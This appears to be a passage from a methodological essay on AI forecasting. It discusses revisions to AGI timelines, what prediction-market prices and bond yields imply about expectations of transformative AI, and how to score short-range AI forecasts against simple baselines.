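Smoothing treats every three-year change in a forecast the same way, whether the forecaster has read a new study or is just in a different mood. To distinguish the two, the organiser has to ask forecasters why they changed their forecasts. The AI Futures Project publishes unusually detailed reasons for its forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI, and his colleague Eli Lifland is a superforecaster who ranked first in RAND's forecasting programme.

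In December 2025 the group replaced its forecasting model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model did, largely because partly automated research speeds up progress less in the new model. A change like this may improve the forecast, but it isn't evidence that AI progress slowed in 2025.

By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) give four main reasons in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They switched to METR's new set of tasks, added results for three new models, and revised their estimates of how quickly the METR time horizon doubles. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one,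 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The first two reasons are changes in data. The doubling time is a judgement based on those data, and the lower requirement is a more personal judgement about one model. A simple calculation shows roughly how much these two judgements mattered. Kokotajlo's doubling time fell from 5.5 months to 4. If a working year has 2,000 hours and the time horizon starts at 1.5 hours, it has to double about 12.0 times to reach three years and 10.4 times to reach one year.

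| Doubling time | Wait for a three-year horizon | Wait for a one-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 65.8 months | 57.1 months |
| 4 months | 47.9 months | 41.5 months |

Together, the two changes shorten the wait by about 24 months. The faster doubling accounts for 18 of those months if applied first and 16 if applied second. Its average contribution is about 17 months, which leaves 7 or 8 for the lower requirement. The group's actual model also includes accelerating progress, so its dates are different, but an organiser can use the same method with any model by changing one input at a time and recording the result.

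The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved the dates only slightly earlier even though the group had added two new ways to forecast coding automation. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, and the other uses the companies' revenue. A forecast that barely moves after a change of method probably depends less on the details of any one model.

The largest revision came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of this before 2029. In November, all of the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed development. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's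 No Time*, Lifland said his own median had moved from about 2030 to 2027.

Lifland and colleagues named a METR report on Anthropic as the most important reason for revising their forecast. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

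An outcome that unlikely could mean that the model was wrong, that the measurement was wrong, or that something improbable happened. METR's estimate was rough, and METR said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace wouldn't surprise it. Suppose METR would report an effect this large 90% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. The chance that the effect is real would then rise from 4% to (0.04 × 0.9) / (0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.1), or 27%. If the forecasters had doubts about their model and should have started from 20%, the chance would be 69%. The size of the revision therefore depends as much on how far they trusted their old model as on what METR found.

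Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion. They also forecast from the new estimate in several ways. Keeping only the simulated futures that matched the estimate gave a median of February 2027, while extrapolating AI company staff's reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028.

Outsiders can't easily check the report either. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR saw test scores for unreleased models and interviewed staff, but Anthropic redacted much of the published version. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify. A panelist who cites the report relies on METR's judgement of evidence the panelist hasn't seen.

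Some of the November revisions may have been late reactions to older news. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier, when it released Claude Opus 5.5. Anyone who believed that estimate should have revised their forecast then and reacted much less to METR's figure. An organiser who surveyed the panel only in November would attribute the whole change to the METR report.

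Other evidence from the same month pointed in the opposite direction. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam used data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He found that the length of real research tasks AI could handle at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's results would suggest. Both findings could be correct, since METR estimated the overall pace of progress at one company and Naam looked at the length of tasks at others. If half of a panel cites METR and the other half cites Naam, the median forecast may not change even though most panelists have changed their minds.

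### Greenblatt's revision after GPT-5

Ryan Greenblatt's forecasts from the year before are a useful comparison because he gave probabilities for two dates and explained what he had expected to see. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives his chances of AI that can fully automate AI research:

| | January 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| By the start of 2029 | 25% | 15% |
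| By the start of 2033 | 50% | 45% |

If the hazard rate before each date were constant, the passing of nearly eight months would by itself have lowered the 25% to about 21.5% and the 50% to about 47%. That leaves at least 6 points of real change in the nearer forecast but only about 2 in the farther one, which is too little to distinguish from rounding. In January he gave automation a 33% chance of arriving between 2029 and 2033 if it hadn't arrived by 2029, and in August he gave it 35%, so he had changed his mind mainly about the years before 2029.

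His reasons fit this pattern. He had thought AI might reach a METR time horizon of eight hours at 50% success by August, but progress had been only somewhat faster than the historical rate, without any very large jump. To reach a one-month horizon at 80% success by the start of 2028, the time horizon would have to double every 96 days, compared with every 135 days so far in 2025. He gave that a 25% chance and expected full automation to take substantially longer.

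One reader asked whether Greenblatt was reacting too strongly to a single model, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap rather than as capable as possible. This objection is weaker against the trend over the whole year, which didn't depend on GPT-5 alone. Greenblatt noted that faster progress in 2025 was a reason to raise the 2033 forecast, but he thought the lack of a large jump outweighed it.

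By the following spring, Greenblatt seemed to have reversed course. In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader noted that a commenter who appears to be Greenblatt now expected automation earlier than he had at the start of 2025. New models had come out since August, so the reversal doesn't show that the August revision was noise. But the same commenter had just thought more carefully, moved toward slightly later dates, and corrected a comparison of his dates with Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. He added that his views "aren't that stable on reflection". No new model came out between his two answers, so the difference between them gives a rough idea of how much his forecasts vary without any news.

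## Reading AI expectations from market prices

Investors lose money when they misjudge the future, so people who distrust surveys often look to market prices instead. Two kinds of price are relevant to long-range AI forecasts. Prediction-market contracts pay out if a stated event happens, so their prices look like probabilities. Interest rates on long-term bonds depend partly on how much wealth people expect to have when the bonds mature, so they should move if investors expect AI to transform the economy. Inferring expectations from either kind of price requires assumptions about interest and risk, which can affect the result more than the price itself does.

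### Why a ten-year contract can keep the wrong price

In a typical prediction market, traders can buy "yes", which pays $1 if an event happens, or "no", which pays $1 if it doesn't. The losing contract pays nothing. If "yes" costs 30 cents, "no" costs about 70. The usual reason for trusting such a price is that anyone who thinks it is wrong can make money by trading, and their trades push it toward the right level. Metaculus collects forecasts without trading, so its medians aren't prices.

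Market prices are a much better guide to traders' beliefs about an election next month than about AGI in ten years. Suppose "yes" trades at 30 cents on a ten-year AGI contract, and a trader believes the true chance is 10%. She can buy "no" for 70 cents and expects to get back 90 cents on average. Her expected return is (0.90 / 0.70)^(1/10) − 1, or 2.5% a year, while a government bond might pay 4% with almost no risk. Even if she were certain that AGI wouldn't arrive, "no" would earn her only 3.6% a year. She therefore buys the bond, and her belief doesn't affect the contract's price.

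The longer the contract has left to run, the more mispriced it has to be before she trades. With n years left, she buys "yes" only if it costs less than 0.10 / 1.04ⁿ, and "no" only if it costs less than 0.90 / 1.04ⁿ.

| Years to expiry | She buys "yes" if its price is below | She buys "no" if the price of "yes" is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6 cents | 13.5 cents |
| 5 | 8.2 cents | 26.0 cents |
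| 10 | 6.8 cents | 39.2 cents |
| 20 | 4.6 cents | 58.9 cents |

If a few enthusiasts left a twenty-year contract at 50 cents, a trader who believed 10% would have no reason to bet against them.

On the ten-year contract, the price can be 29 cents too high before she acts, but only about 3 cents too low. For an event she considers 90% likely, the reverse is true. Long-dated prices should therefore tend to be too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones. In 2013 the economists Lionel Page and Robert Clemen reported this pattern in a large set of prediction-market trades. Prices were fairly well calibrated close to expiry and clearly biased further from it. Nobody can yet repeat the test for ten-year AI contracts, because it requires many that have already expired.

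An exchange can remove most of this problem by paying interest on open positions. If it invests the traders' money at 4% and passes on all of the interest, her expected return on "no" rises from 2.5% to 6.6% a year, and she has a reason to keep buying it until "yes" falls close to 10 cents. If it pays only 2%, the ten-year contract behaves roughly like the five-year contract in the table. The interest rate on positions is therefore the first thing to check before interpreting the price of a long-dated contract.

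She could also sell early. If other traders came to agree with her within two years, "no" would rise from 70 to 90 cents, a return of 13% a year. But someone would have to buy enough "no" to raise the price that far, and everyone else who puts the probability at 10% would be weighing the same returns.

Thin trading makes correction even less worthwhile. Suppose a trader could lower the price of "yes" from 30 cents to 10 by buying 2,000 "no" contracts, at prices rising evenly from 70 to 90 cents. The contracts would cost $1,600 and be worth $1,800 on average. Even with full interest on positions, the trader would gain only $200 in today's money, which wouldn't pay for a week of research on AGI. Somebody who wanted a striking headline could also push the price back up just as cheaply.

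### What a contract on AGI actually pays for

A contract's price depends on how likely traders think the exchange is to pay, which can differ from how likely they think the event is. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AGI arrives before it expires, and a trader gives that a 10% chance. If AGI arrives, she sees an 80% chance that the exchange recognises it and pays. If it doesn't, she sees a 15% chance that the exchange pays anyway, perhaps because a company announces AGI and the rules count an announcement. The contract is then worth 0.1 × $0.80 + 0.9 × $0.15 = $0.215 to her, of which $0.135 comes from the chance that the exchange pays even though AGI hasn't arrived.

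This worry is plausible, since more than a fifth of the researchers in Cybernews's poll said AGI already exists. A forecaster comparing a contract's price with a panel's answer should check who settles the contract and whether a company's own claim is enough to settle it. If the contract uses different criteria from the panel, the two numbers may differ even if traders and panelists hold the same views about AI.

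A payout is also worth less if the event makes money unimportant. As with the promised payment in 2050, a trader will give less weight to futures in which she would be very rich or dead, so she would pay less for "yes" than the probability she assigns to the event implies, even if her position earned full interest. In the extreme case of a contract on human extinction, nobody can collect on "yes", so its price gives no information about the risk.

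Having money tied up until a contract expires tends to keep the price of an unlikely event too high, while the low value of the payout tends to keep it too low. These errors could cancel out, but the price alone can't confirm that. Contracts that expire within a year avoid most of both errors, so they are more useful for checking a panel's near-term indicators than its forecasts for 2040.

### From interest rates to expected growth

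Government bonds avoid some of these difficulties. Their terms are clear, their markets are enormous, and investors routinely hold them for decades. Inflation-linked bonds are the most useful kind here. Their payments rise with consumer prices, so their yields are real interest rates.

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that long-term real interest rates would rise sharply if investors expected transformative AI. They mean AI that would either push world economic growth above 30% a year or cause human extinction. People have less reason to save today if they expect to be far richer in the future or to die. If everyone wants to save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates.

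To turn this into a formula, consider someone deciding whether to consume a little less today and buy a bond that matures in T years with a real yield of r. Each unit she gives up costs her u′(c₀), the value of one more unit of consumption at today's level. The bond returns e^(rT) units. She discounts these at a rate ρ for impatience and δ for the yearly risk of extinction, and each is worth u′(c_T) to her by then. She stops buying bonds when the cost equals the expected benefit:

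> u′(c₀) = e^(rT) × e^(−(ρ + δ)T) × E[u′(c_T)]

A common assumption is that u′(c) = c^(−γ), where γ describes how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If consumption is certain to grow at a steady rate g, the equation simplifies to

> r = ρ + δ + γg

Economists call this the Ramsey rule. With log utility, γ is 1, so someone twice as rich values an extra unit half as much. If impatience is 1% a year, growth is 2% and there is no risk of extinction, a 30-year bond should yield 1 + 2 = 3%.

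Now suppose investors see a 20% chance that AI raises growth to 10% for the whole 30 years. Average growth rises to 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6%, so it is tempting to conclude that the yield should be 4.6%. But the equation averages the value of extra consumption, not growth itself:

> r = 1% − ln(0.8 × e^(−0.6) + 0.2 × e^(−3)) / 30 = 3.7%

After 30 years of 10% growth, people would be about twenty times richer than today and would hardly notice the bond's repayment. About 98% of the bond's value comes from the scenario without a boom, so its price depends mostly on conditions in that scenario.

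| Chance of a boom, or of extinction, within 30 years | Yield with a 10% growth boom | Yield suggested by average growth | Yield with extinction instead of a boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 3.8% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| 80% | 7.3% | 9.4% | 8.4% |

A larger boom would barely change this result. If growth were so fast that the repayment became worthless, a 20% chance of it would add −ln(0.8) / 30, or 0.74 percentage points, to the 30-year yield, the same as a 20% chance of extinction. The yield therefore can't show whether investors expect extreme growth or extinction, and it rises steeply only when they consider one of them more likely than not.

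Comparing maturities gives some information about timing. If the same boom started only after 15 years, the 30-year yield would be 3.5% and the 10-year yield would stay at 3.0%. The forward rate for years 10 to 30 would be (30 × 3.5 − 10 × 3.0) / 20, or about 3.75%. As with hazard rates, looking at the later years separately makes a distant change easier to see.

### What a real yield of 2.75% rules out

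The Ramsey rule is a theory, and earlier studies had found only a weak or even negative link between growth and interest rates. Chow and colleagues thought this was partly because real rates are hard to measure. They compared yields on inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with economic growth over the following 10, 15 and 20 years. Higher yields tended to come before faster growth. They also found a positive link when they calculated real rates from ordinary bonds and professional inflation forecasts for 89 countries.

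This supports the direction of the effect but is weaker evidence about its size in an AI boom. Twenty-year periods that begin in successive years overlap almost completely, so three decades of data contain very few independent cases, as Chow and colleagues acknowledge. None of these countries has ever grown at close to 30% a year, so applying the result to transformative AI means extrapolating far beyond the data.

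The effect of AI on interest rates could also depend on the kind of growth it brings. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". The Ramsey rule assumes that extra money becomes less valuable as people get richer, which is plausible if growth means more of what they already buy. If AI instead brings new products, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, an extra dollar might be worth more to people in 2050 than it is now. They would then save more, and interest rates might not rise.

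In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), an interview recorded in March 2026, Halperin put the American 30-year real yield at 2.75%, its highest level in 20 to 25 years but within its historical range. He concluded that investors don't expect 30% growth "with any strong degree of confidence". But he said that a smaller acceleration, even to 5% growth a year, would be hard to detect in interest rates. Long-term rates had risen by 3 or 4 percentage points since the depths of the pandemic, probably because of the fight against inflation, and a rise that large could easily hide a modest effect from AI. Companies are also borrowing heavily to build data centres, which probably raises rates whatever savers believe about the future.

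Turning the 2.75% yield into a probability is even harder, because nobody knows how impatient investors are. The table shows the chance of a 10% growth boom implied by this yield if growth is otherwise 2%, utility is logarithmic and there is no extinction risk.

| Impatience | Yield without a boom | Implied chance of a boom |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% a year | 3.0% | None |
| 0.5% a year | 2.5% | 8% |
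| 0% | 2.0% | 22% |

All three values of impatience are within the range that economists use. On this model, the yield rules out widespread confidence in an imminent boom but is compatible with a probability of anywhere from zero to roughly one in five. A panel that gave a boom a 15% chance wouldn't contradict the bond market.

### Economists expect AI progress without a boom

A low yield is evidence against explosive growth, which isn't the same as AGI. Someone can expect very capable AI soon and still expect the economy to grow at a fairly normal rate. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, reports roughly this view among economists.

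The researchers surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. They described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 much as LEAP had, but asked respondents for their own probability of each scenario. On average, the economists put the chance of moderate or rapid progress at 61.4%. Yet the median respondent in every group forecast annual GDP growth of 2.5%, compared with typical official and private forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. Economists who expected no sharp break from past growth cited slow adoption, demographic trends and the economic effects of earlier technologies.

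The economists also forecast growth in a rapid-progress scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even then, their typical forecast was growth of 3.5% a year, about a tenth of what Chow and colleagues call transformative. Their forecasts for this scenario varied much more than their overall forecasts, so the typical figure leaves out a lot of uncertainty.

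If investors expect AI to raise growth only modestly, it should have almost no visible effect on yields. Suppose they see a 25% chance of 3.5% annual growth and otherwise expect 2%. With log utility and a 1% rate of time preference, the 30-year yield rises from 3.0% to 3.3%. An investor with these growth expectations could agree with LEAP's experts that AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 and still accept a yield in that range.

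Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the economy in 2050 mainly because they had different views of how highly capable AI would affect it, and less because they had different views of how fast AI will progress. A forecast of when AGI will arrive doesn't capture that main source of disagreement, so a panel organiser who wants to compare forecasts with bond yields should ask about growth directly, for example the chance that the economy grows at least 10% a year on average over the next 30 years.

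### Bond yields fall when new models come out

Changes in yields may be easier to interpret than their level, because nobody knows what yields would be without AI. If a new model changes investors' expectations, yields should move around its release, while investors' impatience should stay about the same. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks for such movements. Its July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

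The study measured how US government bond yields changed around each AI model release, from 15 trading days before to 15 after, and again with 30 days on each side. It covered ordinary bonds with maturities of 1 to 30 years and inflation-linked bonds with maturities of 2 to 20 years. The measurements began before the release because outside testers sometimes see a model before the public does. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release.

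To see whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi picked random dates within the same calendar years 5,000 times and repeated the analysis. With the 15-day window, random dates rarely produced changes as large as those around the actual releases at maturities of five years or more. After correcting for the number of bonds tested, the p-value was 0.04 with the 15-day window and 0.13 with the 30-day window. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if releases have no effect.) A second test, which allows for one laboratory's release prompting another's, gave p-values of 0.08 and 0.15, respectively. The evidence for a fall is moderate and depends on the choice of window.

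The direction is more surprising. Yields fell, but under the Ramsey rule they should rise if impressive new models make investors expect a boom or a disaster. To check whether investors had found the models disappointing, Andrews and Farboodi divided the releases by whether Metaculus's median date for general AI moved earlier or later around them. The falls were concentrated in the 17 cases where the date moved earlier, when forecasters thought AI progress was speeding up. Yields changed little in the other 13.

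In the simplest model, where everyone shares the same fortunes, the implied changes in expectations are hard to believe. With γ set to 2, the average release would have lowered expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme event by 0.098 points. The second number is twice the first because the Ramsey rule multiplies growth by γ but not the risk of extinction. Over all 30 releases, expected annual growth would have fallen by about 1.5 points, nearly all of the 1.7% that official forecasters expect in the long run.

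Andrews and Farboodi could rule out one version of this explanation. If investors had changed only their estimate of the chance that money becomes worthless, through extinction or unlimited abundance, ordinary and inflation-linked bonds of the same maturity would have risen in price by the same proportion. At long maturities, ordinary bonds rose more than inflation-linked ones, so something else must have changed as well.

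Other explanations allow for AI affecting people's finances differently. A 2026 paper by Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), models how AI can greatly speed up growth while lowering interest rates. If the gains go mainly to shareholders, people who depend on wages may expect to become poorer and buy safe bonds to protect themselves. In Maresca's main calculation, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. His earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), found instead that the prospect of transformative AI raises rates before it arrives. Whether AI raises or lowers rates evidently depends on who gains from it and how, so any confident reading of yields looks premature.

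Andrews and Farboodi discuss two other possible reasons for yields to fall. Wealthy people save a larger share of their income, so if AI makes them richer, more money flows into bonds. Investors may also think that faster growth would make it easier for the American government to repay its debts. In that case, the price of insurance against a government default should have fallen too, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear sign that it did.

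None of these explanations accounts for why yields fell after good news about AI but didn't rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suspect the bad news wasn't really bad. On another Metaculus question, about whether human-level AI will arrive before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 1.3 points around the "faster" releases and by 0.5 points around the "slower" ones. Most of that movement came from 2022 and 2023, because the probability was already above 95% by late 2023.

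*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields rise around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and fall around releases of closed ones. This would fit with investors caring about who will receive the gains from AI, since open models should spread them more widely. Because these opposite movements can offset each other, the total effect of AI news on yields could be close to zero even if individual releases move them.

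### A check with three-day windows

Long windows include a lot of other news. Sixteen of the 30 releases came in 2025, and each 30-day window covers 61 trading days in total, so a typical trading day that year fell inside nearly four windows. Andrews and Farboodi use a regression to separate the overlapping effects, but this works cleanly only if every release affects yields in the same way.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, measured changes in the natural rate of interest over windows of only three days around 26 AI releases. The natural rate is the real short-term rate that should prevail once temporary shocks have passed, and they estimated it from bond prices with four different models. It rose by about one percentage point from its low in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025, but fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points during the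 AI release windows, depending on the model. The declines weren't due to just one or two dates.

This supports the finding that yields fall around releases, and it suggests that AI news is unlikely to have caused the overall rise in real rates. But the statistical evidence is thin, because only one of the four estimates is significant at the 5% level. Christensen and Rudebusch also found that the natural rate fell by 0.06 to 0.39 points around Federal Reserve meetings in the same period, so some of the AI result may reflect whatever was lowering rates around those meetings. But the natural rate rose by 0.17 to 0.34 points around news about the government's budget.

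Short windows assume that investors work out what a release means within a day or two, which seems optimistic for a technology whose users are still discovering what it can do. If investors learn about a model gradually over the following months, both studies will miss most of the effect.

### Why share prices are even harder to read

Share prices of AI companies are an ambiguous measure of AI expectations because they combine expected profits with the interest rate used to discount them. A standard formula values a share at D / (k − g), where D is next year's dividend, k is the return investors require and g is the dividend's growth rate. With a dividend of $4, a required return of 7% and growth of 3%, the share is worth $100. If AI raises both the growth rate and the required return by two percentage points, the share is still worth $4 / (0.09 − 0.05) = $100, even though expectations have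 changed a great deal.

Chow and colleagues prefer interest rates to share prices for reading expectations about AGI. Fear of catastrophe lowers share prices, while hope of profits raises them. A single company's shares can also rise because investors expect it to take customers from a rival, which is unrelated to when AGI will arrive.

The data, like the theory, are ambiguous. Andrews and Farboodi found no lasting unusual movement around model releases in either the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, or the shares of Nvidia, which makes chips for several leading AI laboratories. Investors may still have learned something about AI from these releases, because opposing effects may have cancelled out or investors may have priced the releases in before the measurement window opened.

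### Could the bond market simply be wrong?

When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published their argument online in January 2023, they said low real interest rates meant either that transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or that investors were badly underestimating it. Maresca's model adds a third possibility, in which investors expect transformative AI and rates stay low anyway.

The case for trusting investors is that anyone who spotted a mistake this large could make a fortune from it. Someone who expects real rates to rise can borrow a 30-year bond, sell it and buy it back later at a lower price. If the 30-year yield rose from 2.75% to 3.75%, a bond that makes a single payment at maturity would lose about 25% of its value. Large funds have the money to make this trade and can hire people who understand AI.

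But the trade pays only if other investors change their minds in time. If they take ten years, the bond has only 20 years left, and the same rise in yields lowers its price by 18%. That is a return of about 1.7% a year, before the cost of borrowing the bond. If investors change their minds only after a boom or a disaster has begun, the trader makes the profit when they have little use for it. The obstacles that let a ten-year AGI contract stay mispriced therefore let bonds stay mispriced too, although traders can at least buy and sell bonds cheaply.

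People who expect extinction could also act on that belief by borrowing now and spending the money. A loan of $100,000 at a real rate of 2.75% grows to about $226,000 over 30 years, which would appeal to anyone who doubts she will be alive to repay it. However, no bank lends to ordinary people for 30 years at the government's rate without collateral. Many people who fear extinction would also rather keep their savings in case they survive. Their fears could therefore be widespread and still barely affect yields.

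Other investors are betting heavily on AI. Halperin noted that people in San Francisco are committing tens of billions of dollars and their own careers to the belief that another industrial revolution is coming soon. Andrews and Farboodi cite a 2026 model by Wachter and Wachter in which large technology companies' spending on AI makes sense only if they expect high but very uncertain economic growth. The companies may be better informed than bond investors, or they may be overconfident. They may also be spending partly to keep up with one another, in which case their spending is weaker evidence of high expected growth than the model assumes.

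## Scoring AI forecasts and what the results show

Many short-range AI forecasts have come due since 2021, so organisers can compare them with what happened. These comparisons show whether forecasters beat a simple rule and in which direction they tend to be wrong. Most of the forecasts covered between a few months and three years, which is too short to judge how good a forecast for 2050 is.

### Scoring every quantile

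Comparing only the median with the outcome ignores most of what a forecaster said. Suppose two LEAP panelists, Farah and George, both gave 3.4 hours as their median for the METR time horizon at the end of 2026. Farah's 25% and 75% quantiles are 3.0 and 3.9 hours, and George's are 2.5 and 6 hours. Their medians would score the same whatever the outcome. The table shows each forecaster's total pinball score across all three quantiles (lower is better).

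| Outcome | Farah | George |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 hours | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| 6 hours | 3.63 | 2.18 |

Farah's narrow range improves her score if she is right and worsens it if she is wrong. Over many questions, about half of the outcomes should fall between a forecaster's 25% and 75% quantiles, with a quarter below and a quarter above. If most outcomes land above the 75% quantile, the forecasts are too low, too narrow or both.

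Scores also depend on the scale used to measure errors. If the outcome is 6 hours, forecasts of 3 and 9 hours are both off by 3 hours, but the first is too low by a full doubling, while the second is too high by only a little more than half a doubling. Quantities that grow by multiplying, such as revenue or the METR time horizon, are better scored on their logarithms. This doesn't change what forecasters should report, because the median of the logarithm is the logarithm of the median, and the same is true of every other quantile.

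Benchmark scores need a different scale because they can't exceed 100%. A common choice is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Going from 2% to 4% adds 0.71 on this scale and going from 10% to 20% adds 0.81, while going from 10% to 12% adds only 0.20. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the LEAP panel, blames some of his low forecasts on not appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20% (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026).

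### Simple rules as competitors

A forecaster's score means little unless the organiser compares it with the score of a baseline, a simple rule that requires no judgement. One baseline, "no change", forecasts that next year's value will equal this year's, and another extends the recent trend. The forecaster's skill is 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score), so 0% means no better than the baseline and 100% means perfect.

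The choice of baseline can make a forecaster look more skilled. Between December 2018 and December 2019, Metaculus and the AI Index collected 2,700 predictions on 100 questions about AI. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports an average Brier score of 0.146 for the community on the questions that had resolved by then, and calls this notably better than an uninformed forecaster. Somebody who always said 50% would score 0.25, which makes the community's skill 42%. But about 30% of Metaculus yes-or-no questions resolve "yes", according to Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. If the AI questions were typical, somebody who knew only this rate and always said 30% would score 0.21, and the community's skill would fall to 30%.

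Trend baselines are also a problem because someone has to choose where the trend starts. The METR time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours when LEAP's spring survey opened, with a little over eight months of 2026 left. If it doubled every 5.5 months, it would reach 4.3 hours by the end of December. If it doubled every 4 months, it would reach 6.4 hours. Kokotajlo had recently switched from the slower rate to the faster one. If the outcome is 5 hours, a forecast of 6 is less accurate than the slower trend but more accurate than the faster one. The resolution criteria should therefore specify how the trend is chosen, so that an organiser can't decide afterwards whether the forecaster beat the baseline.

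### Four benchmarks, fewer than two tests

AI questions also tend to come out the same way. One better training method can raise scores in mathematics, programming and reading at once, and everyone who missed it is then wrong on all three. If n questions have errors with a correlation of r between each pair, they carry as much information as this many independent questions:

> n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

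Four benchmarks with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 1.6 independent ones. Forty would be equivalent to 1.95, and adding more would never bring the total above 2.

Telling good forecasters from mediocre ones takes a lot of questions. Bosse and colleagues illustrate this by comparing a well-calibrated forecast of 70% with a poor one of 60%. If the true chance is 70%, the better forecast's Brier score is better by an average of only 0.01 per question, while the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.09. For the average gain to be twice its standard error, the organiser needs about 340 independent questions. If the questions have a correlation of just 0.01 with each other, 340 of them provide only as much information as 77 independent ones.

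One way to get more forecasting questions is to have AI agents write and resolve them, as Bosse and colleagues did with 1,499 questions on many subjects. These questions all resolved within about three months, so they provide evidence only about short-range forecasting skill.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the best-documented test so far. Its 169 superforecasters and experts made their forecasts between June and October 2022, before ChatGPT came out. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The table shows the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what AI achieved, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

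| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred. To measure how surprising the results were, an analyst can treat each group as one forecaster and each figure as the chance the group gave to a result at least this good. A calibrated forecaster's figures would be spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The analyst can then convert each figure to a position on a bell curve. The superforecasters' 9.3% is 1.32 standard deviations below the middle, and their four figures average 1.40 below it. If the questions were independent,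 a calibrated forecaster's average would be this low about one time in 400. If the questions had a correlation of 0.5, the four would count as 1.6 independent questions, and an average this low would occur about one time in 26.

For the experts, the same calculation gives one time in 15 if the questions were independent, and one in six if they weren't. So the case that superforecasters underestimated AI is fairly strong, while the experts could easily have been unlucky. (The 0.5 is an assumption. Nobody can measure the correlation well from four questions.)

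Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which isn't statistically significant. Educated members of the public were 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant.

Individual forecasters failed to beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend.

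The Forecasting Research Institute attributes part of this to the mix of questions. Many concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, and a forecast of no change is hard to beat on those. That forecast must have done very badly on the AI outcomes, but they were only four of 38. Organisers should therefore publish the comparison separately for each subject, because a rule that predicts well on nuclear weapons can be useless on AI benchmarks.

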